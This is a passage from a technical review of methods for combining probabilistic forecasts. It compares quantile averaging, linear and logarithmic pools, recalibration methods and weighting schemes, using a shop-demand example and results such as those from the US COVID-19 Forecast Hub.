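The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from panels of experts. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested the statistical accuracy of quantile averages in 49 studies where experts gave probability distributions for unknown quantities. His test rejected 28 of the 49 averages at the 5% level, and 15 of those 28 failed even the much stricter 0.1% level. If all the averages had been accurate, he would have expected only two or three rejections at the 5% level.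 The quantile average was also the most informative of the combinations he compared, meaning that its distributions were the narrowest, so they were often overconfident.

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider how wide the original forecasts were. Suppose two unbiased forecasters have normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, and both report this correctly. The quantile average also has a standard deviation of 10. This is narrower than the linear pool but still too wide unless their errors are perfectly correlated, because averaging the forecasts reduces the error.

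Now suppose both forecasters overconfidently state a standard deviation of 7. The quantile average also has a standard deviation of 7, which is almost exactly right if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the quantile average is too narrow and the linear pool is almost exactly right. Quantile averaging does worst when experts are overconfident and make similar mistakes, because it keeps their average overconfidence and adds no spread for their disagreement.

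Quantile averaging works better for deep ensembles, in which a programmer trains the same neural network several times from different random starting points. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared ways of combining such networks in simulations and on forecasts of wind gusts, and found that quantile averaging beat the linear pool. They also made it more flexible by adding a constant and letting the weights add up to something other than 1:

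$$F^{-1}(\alpha)=a+w_0\sum_{i=1}^nF_i^{-1}(\alpha).$$

They choose $a$ and $w_0$ to minimise the CRPS on past data. If the shop's records showed that a standard deviation of 7.5 was too small, it could use $w_0=0.6$ and $a=-22$. The combined forecast would keep its mean of 110, but its standard deviation would rise to 9.

### Different futures or noisy readings of one future?

A team with no track record can't test which average works better. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, suggest choosing based on why the forecasts differ. If each forecast describes a possible future, the spread between them is real uncertainty, and the linear pool is appropriate because it keeps that spread. If each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the spread between them is like sampling error, and quantile averaging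 is the better choice because it averages the noise out.

Suppose A expects a rival shop to reopen next week and B expects it to stay closed. Demand will then be near 100 or near 120, and probably not in between. The quantile average puts 50% of its probability between 105 and 115, whereas A puts only 24% there, B 16% and the linear pool 20%. But if A and B are two analysts who fitted similar models to different samples of the same sales records, 110 is a sensible centre for the forecast, and the linear pool's two peaks are due to sampling variation.

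Howerton and colleagues tested the idea on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models with different transmission rates predicted the total number of cases over a year. Two assumed that people stay immune after infection, which limits the total to 1,000. The other two assumed that immunity wanes, which can bring the total to between 1,500 and 2,000. The linear pool kept both possibilities, but the quantile average had its upper peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, in the gap between the two ranges. When they simulated a range of true epidemics, the linear pool had the better CRPS in 84% of them.

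The result was different for the highest weekly number of cases. An epidemic peaks before immunity has had time to wane, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. The quantile average did better 54% of the time, and 71% of the time when the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so the differences between models were noise. These percentages don't show how much better it did. The simulated epidemics also came from the same family of models as the forecasts, unlike real epidemics.

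The criterion is most useful when nobody will be able to check the forecasts, for example when planners combine projections for a policy that the government may not adopt. It is less helpful when forecasts differ for several reasons, as they usually do. Howerton and colleagues suggest that planners may then need to average quantiles within groups of similar models and pool probabilities across the groups. They also recommend checking whether the choice of method changes the decision.

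### Trimming, medians and angles

Some methods fall between the two averages or deal with outliers. Trimming leaves out some forecasts and averages the rest, and this can be done separately for each level of demand. Suppose five forecasters have means of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first four and 30 for the last. Their probabilities that demand will be at or below 100 are 50%, 16%, 2%, 0.1% and 9%, which average 15%. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest, and the remaining three average 9%. At 130, the forecaster with a mean of 140 gives the lowest probability, so exterior trimming drops that forecast instead of the one with a mean of 130.

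Exterior trimming usually narrows the linear pool, which helps when the component forecasts are scattered or some are too wide. Interior trimming drops the central probabilities, which widens the pool. This helps when forecasters are overconfident and agree with each other.

In the epidemic simulation, Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate. For the weekly peak, trimming improved the linear pool in 69% of cases, but a quantile average, trimmed or untrimmed, was best in 59%. For total cases, one of the linear pools was best in 70%. Trimming reduced the outlier's effect, but the better kind of average still depended on the quantity being forecast.

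The median is the most extreme form of exterior trimming. It uses the middle CDF at each level of demand, so one extreme forecast can't move it far. The median of the probabilities and the median of the quantiles give the same distribution in most cases, because the middle curve is the same whether it is read vertically or horizontally. With only two forecasters, such as A and B, the median is the simple average, so the two versions differ. Real-time ensembles such as that of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub have used the median for its robustness. It doesn't correct overconfidence, so if the forecasters agree and their distributions are all too narrow, the median will be too narrow as well.

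Taylor and Meng propose averaging along slanted lines that slope down to the right. Each line crosses both CDFs, and the midpoint between the crossings is a point on the combined CDF. For example, a line might cross A's CDF at a demand of 100, where the probability is 0.5, and B's at a demand of 112, where it is 0.055. The midpoint is a demand of 106 and a probability of 0.28. Parallel lines give the other points. Horizontal lines give the quantile average, and vertical lines give the linear pool.

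They prove that this angular average has the same mean as the other two and a smaller variance than the linear pool. Under some further conditions, its variance increases steadily with the angle, from that of the quantile average to that of the linear pool. The shop could decide how much of the disagreement to keep by choosing the angle with the best average CRPS on past data.

The meaning of the angle depends on the units, however. The line from 100 to 112 slopes at about 2° if the horizontal axis counts single units, and at about 75° if it counts hundreds. In Taylor and Meng's example, two normal forecasts produce two peaks only above about 85°. They therefore recommend searching the whole range of angles, and try every whole degree from 0 to 90. If the scale of demand changes, the shop would need to rescale the axis or choose the angle again.

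### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of adding them. Each component density is raised to the power of its weight, and a constant $c$ makes the result integrate to 1:

$$f(y)=c\prod_{i=1}^n f_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

For normal components, the logarithm of each density is a quadratic in $y$, and a weighted sum of quadratics is also a quadratic. The logarithmic pool is therefore normal, with

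$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{w_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Precision is the reciprocal of the variance. The pool's precision is the weighted average of the component precisions, and its mean gives more weight to the more precise forecasters. For A and B with equal weights, the pool has a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of 6.3.

The mean of 116 is the same as in Bates and Granger's best combination for independent errors, because both methods weight forecasts by precision. But the variance is 40, twice the 20 in their calculation. Weights that add up to 1 average the precisions, as if A and B had much the same information. If both weights were 1, the precisions would add and the variance would be 20, which is right if A's and B's errors are independent.

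The logarithmic pool also gives each forecaster a veto. If A gives some range of demand zero probability, so does the pool, however likely B thinks it is. The linear pool would still give that range half of B's probability. The logarithmic pool has one theoretical advantage. If all the forecasters receive the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling, which isn't true of the linear pool.

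Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of pool to the choice of scoring rule. Take a quantity with a finite number of outcomes and a proper score for which higher is better. Let $G(p)$ be the score that a forecaster with belief $p$ expects from reporting it honestly, and let $g$ be the gradient of $G$. Their rule chooses the combined forecast $p^*$ so that

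$$g(p^*)=\sum_i w_i\,g(p_i).$$

For the Brier score, $G$ is the sum of the squared probabilities and $g(p)$ is $2p$, so the rule averages probabilities and gives the linear pool. For the log score, $G$ is the sum of $p\ln p$ and $g(p)$ is $\ln p+1$, so the rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities and gives the logarithmic pool.

They prove that this pool has the largest guaranteed improvement over the average expert. In their example, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 31%. Reporting 31% beats the models' average log score by 0.17 whether or not the hurricane hits. Reporting 35% beats it by 0.30 if the hurricane hits but only 0.10 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the linear pool improves on the models' average by the same amount whether or not the hurricane hits.

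This is a reason to use the linear pool if the CRPS matters, since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. But the pool is only guaranteed to score at least as well as the average expert, not to be calibrated.

### Correcting the spread of the linear pool

The shop could also keep the linear pool and correct its width using past outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan study two ways of doing this. The spread-adjusted pool rescales each component around its own median $\mu_i$ before averaging:

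$$G_c(y)=\sum_i w_iF_i\!\left(\mu_i+\frac{y-\mu_i}{c}\right).$$

A value of $c$ below 1 narrows the components, a value above 1 widens them, and $c=1$ gives the ordinary linear pool. If the components are already calibrated, $c$ must be below 1.

Rescaling doesn't bring the components closer together. For A and B with equal weights, the variance of the adjusted pool is $62.5c^2+100$, where the 100 comes from their disagreement, so no choice of $c$ can bring the standard deviation below 10. A small $c$ would turn the forecast into two sharp peaks. The adjustment also can't correct components that are all biased in the same direction. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that in some such cases no value of $c$ gives the right PIT variance of 1/12.

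The beta-transformed pool changes the pool's probabilities instead. It applies the CDF of a beta distribution, $B_{\alpha,\beta}$, to the pool's CDF:

$$G_{\alpha,\beta}(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_i w_iF_i(y)\right).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the transformed pool is the ordinary linear pool. Equal parameters above 1 push probabilities towards 0 and 1, which narrows the distribution. With both at 1.5, a pool probability of 0.90 becomes 0.95, and the shop's 0.9 quantile falls from 124.3 to 122.6. Unequal parameters shift the distribution and can correct a bias.

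Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, for continuous components that cover the same range as the outcome, some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives a PIT variance of 1/12. This is weaker than calibration, because a PIT histogram can have the right variance without being flat. The shop must also estimate the parameters, and the theorem doesn't guarantee good estimates.

In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) propose a Gaussian pool with parameters that are easier to interpret. The pool converts each CDF value to a standard normal quantile, averages the quantiles, subtracts a location parameter, divides by a spread parameter and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights and no correction, it combines A and B into a normal distribution with mean 113.3 and standard deviation 6.7. A spread parameter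 of 1.2 would increase the standard deviation to 8.

In *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024) correct the individual forecasts while combining them. They sort the simulated values that make up each forecast and give every rank its own weight, so a forecaster can count for more in one part of the distribution than in another. On operational wind speed forecasts, their method was 10–18% more accurate than a linear pool with optimised weights and 20–30% more accurate than one with equal weights.

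### A simulation with calibrated forecasters

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the corrections in a setting where every component is calibrated. The outcome is

$$Y=X_0+X_1+X_2+1.1X_3+\varepsilon,$$

where all five variables on the right are independent and standard normal. Three forecasters all see the public signal $X_0$. Each also sees one private signal, $X_1$, $X_2$ or $X_3$, and reports the correct distribution given what they know. For example, the first reports a normal distribution with mean $X_0+X_1$ and variance 3.21. The third is slightly sharper because their private signal matters more. Gneiting and Ranjan chose the weights and corrections that maximised the log score on 500 simulated cases, then tested the forecasts on another 500.

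| Forecast | PIT variance (target 0.083) | Typical standard deviation | Log score on test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster 1 | 0.081 | 1.79 | −2.018 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.086 | 1.79 | −2.022 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | −1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool was overdispersed, as theory predicts for calibrated components, and wider than any individual forecaster's density. It still beat the best forecaster by 0.070. Correcting the spread added another 0.030 to 0.036, so most of the improvement came from combining the forecasts. The fitted $c$ was 0.78, and the beta parameters were 1.49 and 1.44. All three pools gave forecaster 3 the largest weight, 0.53 in the linear pool and about 0.45 in the corrected ones.

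The corrected pools were nearly calibrated, but they did not use all the information in the three forecasts. For someone who knew how the simulation worked, the best prediction of $Y$ from the three means is 0.48 times each of the first two plus 0.57 times the third. That forecast has a standard deviation of 1.43 and an expected log score of about −1.78. Its coefficients add up to 1.52. Each private signal appears in only one forecast, so an average gives it too little weight, and no choice of weights that add up to 1 can fix this.

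On real data, the corrections helped more when the linear pool was more overdispersed. For the Seattle temperature forecasts, the log score rose from −2.010 for the linear pool to −1.961 for the spread-adjusted pool and −1.960 for the beta-transformed pool. The corrected pools had a typical standard deviation of about 1.8°C, compared with 2.15°C for the linear pool. For daily S&P 500 returns, one component modeled changing volatility and the other modeled the changing mean. The linear pool was only slightly overdispersed, and the corrections improved its log score by 0.001. A single model of both volatility and mean scored better than all the pools, by 0.003 to 0.004.

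Gneiting and Ranjan conclude that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when there is little past data, since every extra parameter adds estimation error. They think correcting the components before combining them may help if all are too narrow or too wide, or if their dispersion varies a lot.

### Corrections that change over time

A correction that the shop estimates only once may become outdated. If A and B usually agree in summer and differ in winter, their pool will be much too wide only in winter, and a single value of $c$ will be wrong all year. Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time. Like the beta-transformed pool, their method applies an increasing function $\tau$ to the pool's CDF. If $u$ is the pool's PIT, the log score changes by $\log\tau'(u)$.

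By this formula, the expected gain from a correction can't exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT's distribution from the uniform one. If a normal forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation 25% too large, a correction can add at most about 0.04 per period. If the forecast is calibrated, there is nothing to gain, and a badly estimated correction will make it worse.

Wu and Griffin compared two kinds of function, the beta CDF and a more flexible spline made of several joined pieces, and estimated each in three ways. The static version weights all past PIT values equally. The adaptive version updates the function after every outcome, using several speeds at once and giving more weight to those that have worked best. The third version adds a small neural network that takes the shape of the current forecast, including its width and skewness, as input before the outcome is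 known.

They tried these on seven simulated scenarios. When the pool was always too narrow or always biased, the static version was best, and the others did worse by about 0.015 to 0.022 per period because they reacted to noise. The adaptive version without the network beat the static one in only one scenario, in which the forecasters alternated between long spells of agreement and disagreement. The pool's PIT histogram was almost flat there because the two kinds of error cancelled out over the sample. The static version therefore corrected little, and the adaptive one beat it by 0.072 with the spline and 0.091 with the beta function.

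The network helped most when the forecasters began to disagree. It improved the log score by about 0.2 in the first period of a spell of disagreement, while the other versions gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods. The network could react immediately because the pool visibly widens when its components move apart. In two scenarios where outcomes clustered around two or three separate values, the beta functions couldn't restore a flat histogram, but the splines removed most of the distortion.

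The gains on real data were smaller. Wu and Griffin combined 32 models of monthly returns for nine currencies between 1990 and 2020. The pool was already close to calibrated for most of the currencies, and no correction improved its log score significantly. Some corrections lowered the score, and the static spline lowered it by about 0.04 per month for the Canadian dollar and the Norwegian krone.

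The pool of four models tended to overpredict quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014. With any of the six corrections, its PIT values passed the tests for uniformity. The static beta function improved the log score most, by 0.032 per quarter, but this gain was not significant. The static spline worsened it by 0.045, probably because it had 13 parameters to estimate from at most 150 outcomes. The adaptive versions improved the intervals significantly. The adaptive beta function, for example, reduced the 95% interval score from 1.46 to 1.33.

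### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Bayesian predictive synthesis, which McAlinn and West developed, builds the correction into the combination. It treats the component forecasts as data about the outcome. In the version that Wu and Griffin test, an unknown value is drawn from each component's distribution and multiplied by that component's coefficient. Each period's outcome equals the sum of these products, plus an intercept and random noise. The intercept corrects a shared bias, and the coefficients reflect how much each component adds given the others. After every outcome, Bayes' rule updates the intercept, the coefficients and the size of the noise, all of which can drift over time. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so in principle the method could learn a combination like the one in the simulation above, whose coefficients add up to 1.52. It has to estimate many more quantities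 than a linear pool does, and Wu and Griffin set aside 50 periods to train it.

In their inflation data, Bayesian predictive synthesis had a log score about 0.09 per quarter better than the linear pool's over the last 100 quarters, and most attempts at recalibration made it worse. For the exchange rates, it was about as accurate as the linear pool, but its 90% intervals were wider for all nine currencies and contained up to 96% of the outcomes. Recalibrating it with the adaptive beta function significantly improved its log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 per month.

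## Choosing the weights, in theory and in real-time tests

Bayesian predictive synthesis has to learn many quantities from past outcomes. A simpler approach is to keep the linear pool and learn only each forecaster's weight. The earlier examples gave A and B equal weights. If the shop has kept their past forecasts and records of the demand that followed, it can look for the weights that would have given the pool the best score.

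### Maximising the past log score

Hall and Mitchell (2007), in *Combining density forecasts*, proposed doing this with the log score. Let $f_{it}(y_t)$ be the density that forecaster $i$ gave to the outcome in period $t$. They choose the nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, that maximise the pool's average log score over $T$ past periods:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_{it}(y_t)\right).$$

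The same weights minimise the pool's estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

Suppose A and B had issued the same forecasts as this week's in two earlier weeks, when demand was 110 and 115. A's density at 110 was 2.2 times B's, and B's density at 115 was 3.7 times A's. Their average log scores are −4.03 for A and −3.78 for B. The best pool gives A a weight of 0.28 and scores −3.74. With more forecasters, the shop needs a numerical search, which is easy because the average log score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

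On the data used to choose the weights, the pool can't score worse than the best single forecaster, since the search could have given that forecaster all the weight. In later periods, it can. Hall and Mitchell applied the method to simple time-series forecasts of UK inflation and to the fan charts of the Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. They concluded that combining can help but doesn't always.

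An earlier version of the idea was instead too cautious. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, made each weight proportional to $e^{-K_i}$, where $K_i$ is the forecaster's estimated average divergence from the truth. They simulated 500 records of 50 periods in which the outcome could depend on two variables and each forecaster knew only one of them. Even when only forecaster 2's variable mattered, so that forecast 2 was exactly right, the weights stayed around one half. The average divergence per period doesn't grow as the record gets longer, so a longer record doesn't make these weights favor the better forecast more strongly. In another setting, one forecaster got nearly all the weight even though a calibration test rejected both forecasts in more than 88% of the simulations, so a weight near 1 shows that a forecast is better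 than its rivals but not that it is well calibrated.

Maximising the log score, by contrast, is often far too decisive when the record is short. In Vasnev and Pauwels (2013), in *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination*, the two-forecaster case explains why. Let $\delta_t$ be A's proportional advantage in period $t$, $f_A(y_t)/f_B(y_t)-1$. Apart from a constant, the average log score of a pool with weight $w$ on A is then

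$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1+w\delta_t).$$

With one period, the best choice is to give all the weight to the forecaster who did better. With two, both forecasters get positive weight only if each does better once, by a similar margin. Vasnev and Pauwels calculate that this happens 2.9% of the time if each $\delta_t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −10% and 10%, and 6.9% of the time if the range is ±30%. When two forecasts are this similar, the curve is nearly a straight line in $w$, so its highest point is usually at one end.

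One example comes from forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Four small models each used one variable (money growth, unemployment claims, consumer confidence or new manufacturing orders) to give probabilities of a cut, no change or a rise. For the first 41 of 67 meetings between 2002 and 2010, the log-score method put all the weight on the unemployment claims model. The table gives the average log scores over all 67 meetings.

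| Forecast | Average log score |
| --- | --- |
| One model using all four variables | −1.40 |
| Unemployment claims alone | −1.10 |
| New orders alone (best single variable) | −0.93 |
| Pool, weights maximising the past log score | −0.88 |
| Pool, equal weights | −0.86 |
| Pool, weights inversely proportional to the size of each model's average log score | −0.83 |

Every pool beat every individual model, and the differences between pools were much smaller than the gain from pooling. The theoretically optimal method came last among the pools, after relying for years on a model that turned out to be mediocre. Vasnev and Pauwels recommend setting aside a long training period before using such weights. In the last eight meetings, after that much training, the log-score method did almost as well as the inverse weights (−0.70 against −0.69).

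### Why several imperfect models can all keep some weight

Even with a long record, the log-score method may spread the weight over several forecasters. The slope of the curve above at $w=0$ is the average of $\delta_t$, so the method gives A some weight whenever the average of $f_A/f_B$ is above 1. Likewise, B gets some weight whenever the average of $f_B/f_A$ is above 1. Both averages can be above 1 at once, as in the shop's two weeks, where they are 1.25 and 2.09.

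If A's density is always the true one, however, the expected value of $f_B/f_A$ is $\int f_A\,(f_B/f_A)\,dy = \int f_B\,dy = 1$, so B adds nothing and gets no weight in the long run. Several forecasters can keep positive weight indefinitely only if none of them has the true density.

John Geweke and Gianni Amisano developed this theory in 2011 and illustrated it with six models of daily S&P 500 returns. Some models that were clearly inferior on their own had positive weights in the best pool. Geweke and Amisano also showed that removing one model from the pool can reduce another model's positive weight to zero. A weight therefore measures what a forecast adds to the others, so the weights don't rank the individual forecasts.

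Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, starting from a prior and updating by Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the odds of A against B are the product of $f_A(y_t)/f_B(y_t)$ over all past periods. After the shop's two weeks the odds are 0.60, which gives A a weight of 0.37. If the same two weeks then repeated for a year, A's weight under Bayesian model averaging would fall below two in a million, while its log-score weight would stay at 0.28. The log-score pool would keep beating B alone by 0.034 per week, a gain that Bayesian model averaging would give up by putting almost all its weight on B.

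In the long run, Bayesian model averaging puts all the weight on the model with the highest average log score, even if every model is wrong. This is sensible if one of the models is true and the task is to find it, but it is a poor way to combine forecasts that are all approximations, as economic and epidemiological forecasts usually are.

### Weights from the CRPS, and weights for the mean

A shop whose forecasters supply simulated values or quantiles may have no densities to put into the log score. It can choose the weights with the best past CRPS instead. Two forecasters allow an exact formula, based on Krüger's result that the pool's CRPS equals the average of the component scores minus a term for their differences. Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the forecasters' average CRPS, and $D$ the average of $\int (F_A-F_B)^2\,dy$. The pool's average CRPS is

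$$wC_A+(1-w)C_B-w(1-w)D,$$

which is lowest at

$$w^*=\frac12+\frac{C_B-C_A}{2D}.$$

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best weight is 0 or 1, respectively. Forecasters with equal scores get equal weights. A given difference in scores moves the weights further from equal when the forecasts are similar, because combining similar forecasts has little benefit.

If A and B are unbiased, with independent normal errors that match their stated uncertainty, in the long run $C_A$ is 5.6, $C_B$ is 2.8 and $D$ is 4.2. A's best weight is 0.16, which gives the pool an expected CRPS of 2.71, compared with 2.82 for B alone and 3.19 for the equally weighted pool.

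Bates and Granger's formula gives A a slightly higher weight of 0.20 in the same situation. Their weights minimise the squared error of the combined mean and ignore the rest of the distribution. The two answers are close here, but suppose two forecasters always state the correct mean of 100, one with a standard deviation of 5 and the other with 15, and the true standard deviation is 10. Every set of weights gives the same mean, so the past errors of the means contain no information about the best weights for the distribution. The CRPS formula gives the narrow forecast a weight of 0.43 and the wide one 0.57. The pool's expected CRPS is 5.67, close to the true distribution's 5.64 and better than the narrow forecast's 6.10 and the wide one's 5.92.

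Conversely, Mitchell and Hall point out that a better log score for the whole density doesn't imply a more accurate mean or variance. For instance, if the component densities are too narrow, the best density weights may favour a forecaster with a poor mean because including that forecaster widens the combined density.

The difference also appears in real data. Earlier work had studied vector autoregressions, which predict output, prices and interest rates from the past values of all three. It found that equally weighted averages of certain pairs of these models gave point forecasts as good as or better than those of simple one-variable models. Jore, Mitchell and colleagues (2007), in *Combining Forecast Densities from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, found that neither approach gave accurate densities in real time. The densities improved substantially when the researchers gave more weight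 to models that allowed for the sharp fall in the US economy's volatility since the mid-1980s.

Weights can also change with conditions. In 2014, Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide proposed "dynamic pools", in which the weights drift over time and the forecaster updates them after each outcome. They pooled forecasts from two models of the US economy over 1992–2011, one of which included the obstacles firms face in borrowing. That model forecast better during financial distress and worse in calm periods. The drifting weights adjusted quickly enough to beat equal weights, fixed log-score weights and Bayesian model averaging in real time.

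### The forecast combination puzzle

In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for economists' repeated finding that carefully estimated weights often fail to beat a simple average. The puzzle first arose with point forecasts, but it also affects density forecasts, as the Federal Reserve example suggests.

Part of the explanation is sampling error in the estimated weights, which Claeskens and colleagues treat as extra variance in the combination. In 2009, Smith and Wallis worked out the effect for two unbiased point forecasts whose best weights are equal. In that case, estimating the weights can only increase the error, and the extra squared error is roughly the average squared gap between the weighted forecast and the simple average.

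If the shop estimates the weights for $n$ forecasters from $T$ past weeks with independent errors, it has $n-1$ free weights to estimate, and the error variance of the combined forecast rises by a fraction of about $(n-1)/T$. The increase is about 2% for a shop with two forecasters and 50 weeks of data, but more than 20% for an economist with ten forecasters and 40 quarters.

The shop has to compare this with the gain from better weights. For A and B, whose standard deviations are 10 and 5, the best weights reduce the error variance from 31 with equal weights to 20, and estimated weights should do better than equal ones within a few weeks. If the standard deviations were 10 and 9, the best weights would be 0.45 and 0.55, and the variance would fall only from 45.2 to 44.8. The shop would then need about 90 weeks of records before estimated weights were likely to do better than equal ones.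 Most published comparisons involve competent forecasters of similar skill, so equal weights are often close to the best ones.

The arithmetic is similar for densities. If the best weights are all positive and the periods are independent, estimating the weights of $n$ forecasters from $T$ periods by maximising the log score lowers the out-of-sample score by an average of about $(n-1)/(2T)$ per period, relative to the best weights. For ten forecasters and 40 quarters that is 0.11, more than the 0.07 by which Gneiting and Ranjan's linear pool beat its best component in their simulation. The loss doesn't depend on how similar the forecasts are, because similarity makes the weights harder to estimate but makes errors in them matter less, and the two effects cancel.

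Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace the puzzle to the usual way of building combinations. Forecasters first fit each model as if they were going to use it alone, then choose the weights with the models fixed. Frazier and colleagues prove that after this two-step procedure, the usual tests have very little power to detect that one set of weights is better than another, because the uncertainty in the fitted models is much larger than the difference the weights make.

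Their simulation extends one by Smith and Wallis. Each outcome depends on the previous two values. One model uses only the latest value, and the other uses only the value before that. They fitted the models and the weights on half of each sample and tested them on the other half. In one case the best weight on the first model was 0.25, so equal weights were wrong. The test still failed to reject equal weights more than half the time in every sample smaller than 1,000, both for point forecasts under squared error and for densities under the log score. Many economic studies have only around 100 observations. A study that finds no significant difference between estimated and equal weights is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

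Frazier and colleagues recommend choosing the models' parameters and the weights together, in one step, to maximise the score of the combination. A model in a pool doesn't have to fit all the data well. One model can specialise in calm days and another in turbulent ones, provided the pool does well on both. On the S&P 500 returns that Geweke and Amisano had used, the puzzle appeared for some classes of volatility model when they were fitted in two steps and disappeared when they were fitted in one.

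This solution requires control over the models, though. A central bank can refit its own models jointly, but the shop can't refit A and B, and nobody can refit survey respondents. Joint fitting also means estimating more parameters at once, so its theoretical advantage over equal weights holds in large samples. When forecasts come from outside, the weights still have sampling error, and the forecaster combining them has to decide how much to trust the forecasts' track record.

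One answer is to choose weights by past scores but add penalties that stop the method from reacting too strongly to a short record. Francis Diebold, Minchul Shin and Boyuan Zhang (2023) did this with the densities for inflation and real interest rates in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For inflation, their mixtures beat every individual forecaster, including the one who was best in hindsight. From the 2008 recession onwards, the best penalties tended to move probability from the centre of the combined distribution to its tails, which corrected the respondents' overconfidence.

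### Trained and untrained ensembles in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The most thorough real-time test of weights comes from the pandemic. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of academic, government and industry teams and combined them into an ensemble. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on this ensemble. Each team supplied quantiles for reported deaths, and later also for cases, one to four weeks ahead in every state.

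*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub's organisers chose the method. They had two problems. Teams sometimes submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. In Ohio in February 2021, a backlog of old deaths appeared in the data as a sudden spike, and different teams' forecasts then differed by orders of magnitude. The teams' relative skill also changed within weeks.

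The organisers compared untrained ensembles, which give every team equal weight, with trained ensembles, which use past scores. For each team $m$ they computed a relative WIS, $r_m$, which compares the team with the others on the forecasts they have in common. A simple baseline forecast scores 1, and lower is better. The weight of each team was proportional to

$$e^{-\theta r_m},$$

where $\theta$ is zero or positive. With $\theta=0$ all teams count equally. With $\theta=5$, a team with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a team at 1.0. The organisers re-estimated $\theta$ every week to give the ensemble the best recent WIS. This is a frugal design, because it needs only one fitted parameter however many teams there are. For each quantile level, they combined the teams' quantiles by a weighted mean or a weighted median.

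In experiments on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, the trained ensembles beat the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the settings, using the ten best teams over the previous 12 weeks, and tested the methods on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. The trained ensembles were still better for deaths but worse for cases, where their WIS was on average more than 2,000 cases higher than that of the equally weighted median.

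The teams that forecast cases best kept changing. In July 2021, only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. The trained ensemble had raised the model's weight just as its forecasts went wrong. The same happened with another model when the Omicron wave peaked in January 2022. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by a few weeks, and the teams that used this information well kept forecasting well. The trained ensemble for deaths beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week.

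Ray and colleagues also calculated the weights that would have been best each week in hindsight. These changed quickly, and one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, so even perfect data on past performance would be a poor guide to them. The researchers think weights that depend on the phase of the epidemic might do better for models with a long record, for example by giving one model more weight when cases are rising and another more when they are falling.

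In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested a cap on the weight of any single team. For cases, a cap of about 0.2 or 0.3 improved the trained ensemble greatly, mostly around the peaks of waves. For deaths, the cap made little difference unless it was below about 0.3. A cap of 0.1, which gives all ten teams equal weight, didn't help with either. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3 that month. Because Ray and colleagues chose the cap after seeing the waves it would have helped with, its benefit in later waves was probably smaller.

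Ray and colleagues trained each week's weights on the data available that week. This matters for anyone repeating the experiment, because health departments often revised their counts, and an ensemble trained on the corrected figures would have had information that nobody had at the time.

When Ray and colleagues ran the same fixed methods on forecasts from the European hub, however, the equally weighted median beat the trained ensembles for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so selecting the ten best models overall left many countries with only a few forecasts to combine.

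### How the best method changed with the data

James and Kathryn Taylor analysed the Hub's forecasts of deaths at three stages of the pandemic and recommended a different way of combining them each time. In all three studies, the "simple average" is an average of quantiles.

Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, used forecasts of cumulative deaths up to August 2020. In states with fewer than 1,000 deaths, the median's 95% intervals had a 52% better interval score than the simple average's. For the four hardest-hit states and the country as a whole, the median's score was about 15% worse.

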